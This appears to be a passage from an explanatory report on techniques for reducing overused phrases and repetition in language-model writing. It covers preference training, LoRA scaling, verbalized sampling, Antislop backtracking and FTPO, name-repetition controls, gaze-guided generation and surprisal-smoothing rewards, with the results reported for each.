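- **Preference training.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained a model on 570 pairs of answers to favour the plain version over the emphatic one. The rate rose from 60.3 to 68.9.
- **Training on plain examples.** A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned to imitate 797 plain answers. The rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7.

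After the instruction, Sonnet's and Opus's rates dropped to zero, while Haiku's only halved. The three models' average rates, 10.9 in speeches and 17.2 in arguments, were close to the human rates of about 14 and 12 but not representative of any one model.

DPO failed even though the model learned to rank the training pairs correctly. The method rewards making the plain answer more likely relative to the emphatic one. This can happen while both become less likely, as long as the emphatic answer's probability falls further, so the model may still not write the plain answer.

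The successful training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model alone and trains a small addition to it. If one layer of a model has a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, that is 16 million numbers. An adapter of rank 32 trains two tables of 4,000 by 32 instead, or 256,000 numbers, and adds their product to the original table. Multiplying this addition by a number α between 0 and 1 turns the effect up or down:

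| α | Speeches | Promotional texts | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |

At 0.75 the model's arguments matched the human rate, but the pattern no longer appeared in its speeches. Each figure comes from only twelve texts, which may explain the jump to 96. Boggia measured how often the pattern appeared, but not whether the texts kept their meaning or whether readers liked them more.

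### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling is a remedy for repetition that needs only a different request. Zhang and colleagues use it like this:

1. The user asks for five answers, each with a probability.
2. The model writes all five in one reply and states a probability for each.
3. The user keeps all five or draws one at random. To get more unusual answers, the user can ask only for those with a probability below 0.10.

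Zhang and colleagues reason that a model asked for one joke will most likely give the stock joke, and that asking for a range of jokes will most likely produce a range. In creative writing, asking for a range made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning as asking directly did, according to an automatic measure.

Human raters compared pairs of texts on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For poems, the average was 1.90 with direct requests, 2.07 when the model was asked for a list of five, and 2.39 when it was also asked for probabilities. For jokes, the averages were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so nearly all of the gain for jokes came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also casts doubt on the benefit of asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o gave 93% of the right answers within 100 attempts when asked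 for a list, and 87% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better when asked for probabilities.

The basic method somewhat lowered quality, as scored by a language model, though the drop was smaller in larger models. In those larger models, a version that asked the model to reason first improved quality.

More variety doesn't necessarily mean better phrases. When Zhang and colleagues asked directly for stories that began "Without a goodbye", they got three about a vanished woman called Elara. Verbalized sampling produced one about the last star going out, in a universe that had "hummed with the silent symphony of distant suns". The plot is new, but the phrase is showy in a way that trained writers dislike.

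According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models are too repetitive for a given collection of text and others too varied, and further training can move either kind towards the right level.

### Blocking phrases as the model writes

A developer can forbid particular tokens, but one token may begin many words. If "catatonic" consists of "cat" and "atonic", forbidding its first token also removes every other word that starts with that token. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, avoid this by waiting for the whole phrase:

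1. After each token, a program checks whether a banned phrase has appeared.
2. If it has, the program returns to the first token of the phrase.
3. It multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10*s*), where *s* is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1.
4. It discards tokens that are much less likely than the leading one, then draws again.

A mild ban still lets the model use a banned word when it has no good alternative. Suppose a user wants an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" is on the list, and *s* is 0.2. The ban cuts the word's probability a hundredfold, from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next most likely word, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005, about 5% of that. If the program discards any word less than 10% as likely as the top one, only "tapestry" is left.

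Backtracking slowed generation by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list. Paech and colleagues therefore also trained the ban into the model, using a method called final token preference optimisation (FTPO). Each time the program backtracks, it records the text so far, the rejected token and several alternatives. In a story about a princess, it might reject "Elara" and record "Nadia" and "Freya" as alternatives. Training raises the alternatives' scores until they exceed the rejected token's score by a fixed margin, then stops. It also penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens, so that the model's other wording stays much the same.

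The researchers tested the methods on Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, using a list of 8,000 patterns:

| Method | Reduction in banned patterns | Writing score out of 100 | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

Forbidding single tokens lowered the writing score to 28, while the backtracking program removed every banned pattern and slightly raised the score. But GPT-5 gave these scores, and in Shaib and colleagues' study of "slop", its judgments matched copy-editors' judgments little better than chance.

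### When one tell replaces another

Claude Opus 5.5 has dropped some of the phrases its predecessor used most and picked up others, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether removing the old ones caused the new ones. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested this kind of replacement directly, using the names of characters in 44,782 stories by 20 models. The chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name was 7.3% on average.

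An instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Boggia's instruction probably worked better because it described the exact pattern to avoid, whereas the instruction about names didn't specify which ones were clichés.

Next, the researchers gave each model a list of its 20 most common names and told it not to use them. Familiar names, which had accounted for 7.0 points of the 7.3%, fell to 0.2 points, but new names rose to 1.4 points. Gemma began naming characters Hemlock, and Llama 3.3, which had rarely named anyone, used Zorvath 78 times. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because squeezing one part of a balloon makes another part bulge.

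The replacement was only partial, since the total still fell from 7.3% to about 1.6%. Another drawback of the ban was that the share of characters in English stories whose first names appear in official records dropped from 52% to 20%.

The researchers' own method keeps count of new favourites as they appear:

1. The model writes a story with placeholders instead of names.
2. It suggests five sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling.
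3. A program checks how often the model has used each name, both in its earlier stories and in the current run.
4. The program picks the most probable set in which every name is below a 2% limit, or the least repetitive set if none qualifies.
5. It fills in the names and updates the count.

This cut the chance of a shared name to 0.4%, but used about 3.3 times as many tokens. Three readers, one of them the paper's first author, compared stories without knowing which method produced each one. They preferred the new names in 6 of the 8 pairs where a majority had a preference, but found the ordinary story more creative in 7 of 10. Neither result was significant. Comparing two stories at a time also can't show the main benefit, which is that someone who reads many stories won't keep seeing the same names, such as Elara.

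Names are unusually easy to replace because a program can swap one for another without changing the rest of the sentence. A phrase like "verified red" is harder to replace because doing so requires knowing what the test was for.

### Steering by predicted reading time

None of these methods takes the reader's effort into account. Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, built one that does. They trained a copy of GPT-2 on the EMTeC eye-tracking records to predict gaze duration, the time a reader spends on a word before first looking away. This gaze model then guided a small Llama model:

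1. The Llama model proposes ways to continue the text and gives each a probability.
2. The gaze model predicts the reading time for the eight most likely versions.
3. A program calculates a total score for each version: log(probability) + *w* × predicted reading time.
4. It keeps the best versions and repeats the process for the next token.

The weight *w* favours quick reading when negative and slow reading when positive. In an invented example, "subsequently" has a probability of 0.5 and a predicted reading time 0.6 standard deviations above average, while "then" has a probability of 0.3 and a predicted reading time 0.4 below. With *w* at −2, "subsequently" scores −0.69 − 1.2 = −1.89 and "then" scores higher, at −1.20 + 0.8 = −0.40. With *w* at 0, reading time has no effect, so "subsequently" scores higher because it is more probable.

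The researchers generated stories with weights of −2, 0 and 2. One character "had come in second place" in the easy version and was "the perpetual bridesmaid, the perpetual runner-up" in the hard one. Weights beyond 3 in either direction tended to make the text repetitive.

Twelve native and twelve non-native English speakers each read six stories while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements. Gaze durations changed in the intended direction in both groups, and readers rated the stories as harder when the weight was higher. The effect was stronger for non-native speakers, and slowing readers down was easier than speeding them up. Readers' interest in the stories hardly changed.

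For native speakers, word length and familiarity explained the whole effect. The method had mostly learned to choose short, well-known words. This is useful, but it wouldn't fix a phrase like "verified red", where both words are short and familiar. Gaze duration also leaves out rereading. Säuberli and colleagues tried to predict go-past time, which includes rereading, but the predictions were much worse. One reason is that readers often go back because of later words that the model hasn't written yet.

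### Rewarding smoother changes in surprisal

Another approach is to train a model to spread information more evenly. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, started with about 60,000 pairs of answers in which a reward model had marked one as better. Their method scores both answers in each pair:

1. The model being trained calculates the surprisal of every token.
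2. For each run of three tokens with surprisals *a*, *b* and *c*, a program calculates |*a* − 2*b* + *c*|, which is 0 if surprisal changes at a steady rate. The average over the answer measures its local jumpiness.
3. The program also calculates the standard deviation of surprisal over the whole answer.
4. It combines the two: reward = 0.25 × standard deviation − 0.75 × jumpiness, multiplied by a constant.
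5. Training adjusts the model until the better answer's reward exceeds the other's by a set margin.

Two four-token answers can have the same surprisals in a different order and receive very different rewards. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 has a jumpiness of 0, while 2, 8, 4, 6 has a jumpiness of 8. Both have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so their rewards before the constant are about 0.6 and −5.4.

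The formula rewards variation over the whole answer, whereas the original hypothesis would suggest penalising it. Llama 3's win rate against an older GPT-4 was 63% when Li and Xu trained it with this formula, 46% with no extra training, and 21% when they penalised variation instead. A text can therefore move between easy and dense passages if it does so gradually.

The new training method did better than SimPO, an existing one, on some benchmarks and worse on others, with language models as judges. Li and Xu also tested where the models would put the optional "that" in sentences from recorded telephone calls. The model trained with the new method preferred "that" in 676 places where the word smoothed the surprisal, and the SimPO model did so in 617. But each model's own probabilities determined which places counted, and the new model had more of them, so the success rates were close, at 78%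 and 77%. Where "that" was unnecessary, both models still preferred it about 91% of the time.

The formula also uses the model's own surprisal, and no readers took part in the study. Training can therefore make a text score as smoother without making it smoother for people to read.

### What developers say about their newer models

Jackson Kernion, the Anthropic engineer who blamed Claude's style on writing for other models, says he hasn't been this happy with a model's writing since Opus 4.6, according to IT之家. He says the problem is hard and the company will keep working on it.

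IT之家 reports that 10 of 12 writing measures in Arena's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 moved in the direction that Arena considers an improvement. Semicolons fell from 6.1 to 1.6 per 1,000 words, and the average sentence shortened from 12.1 words to 10.0. The average answer grew from 453 words to 481. These changes are consistent with an effort to write less densely, but short sentences can be choppy, and punctuation is weak evidence of whether people understand the text.

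OpenAI's repair of the goblin habit was better documented, because the company had found the reward responsible and could remove it.

### Sentences that lose their tells and stay bad

In Paech and colleagues' experiment, FTPO removed 83% to 92% of the banned patterns from Gemma's writing, but GPT-5's score for the writing barely changed. Either the score missed a real improvement or the remaining wording was no better, which would suggest that overused phrases aren't the main fault in machine prose. Trained writers did come to prefer GPT-4o's prose after Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon trained it on an author's complete works, but that training changed far more than a list of phrases.

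An editor who removes the "not X but Y" pattern from "The vote was not a rejection but a conversation about priorities" gets "The vote was a conversation about priorities." The edited sentence no longer has the telltale pattern, but it gives the reader even less information. A useful correction needs a fact from the minutes, such as "The committee postponed the proposal until next year."

Because such contrasts are sometimes useful, Boggia recommends matching the human rate for each kind of text instead of eliminating them. But a model could match that rate and still use them in the wrong places.
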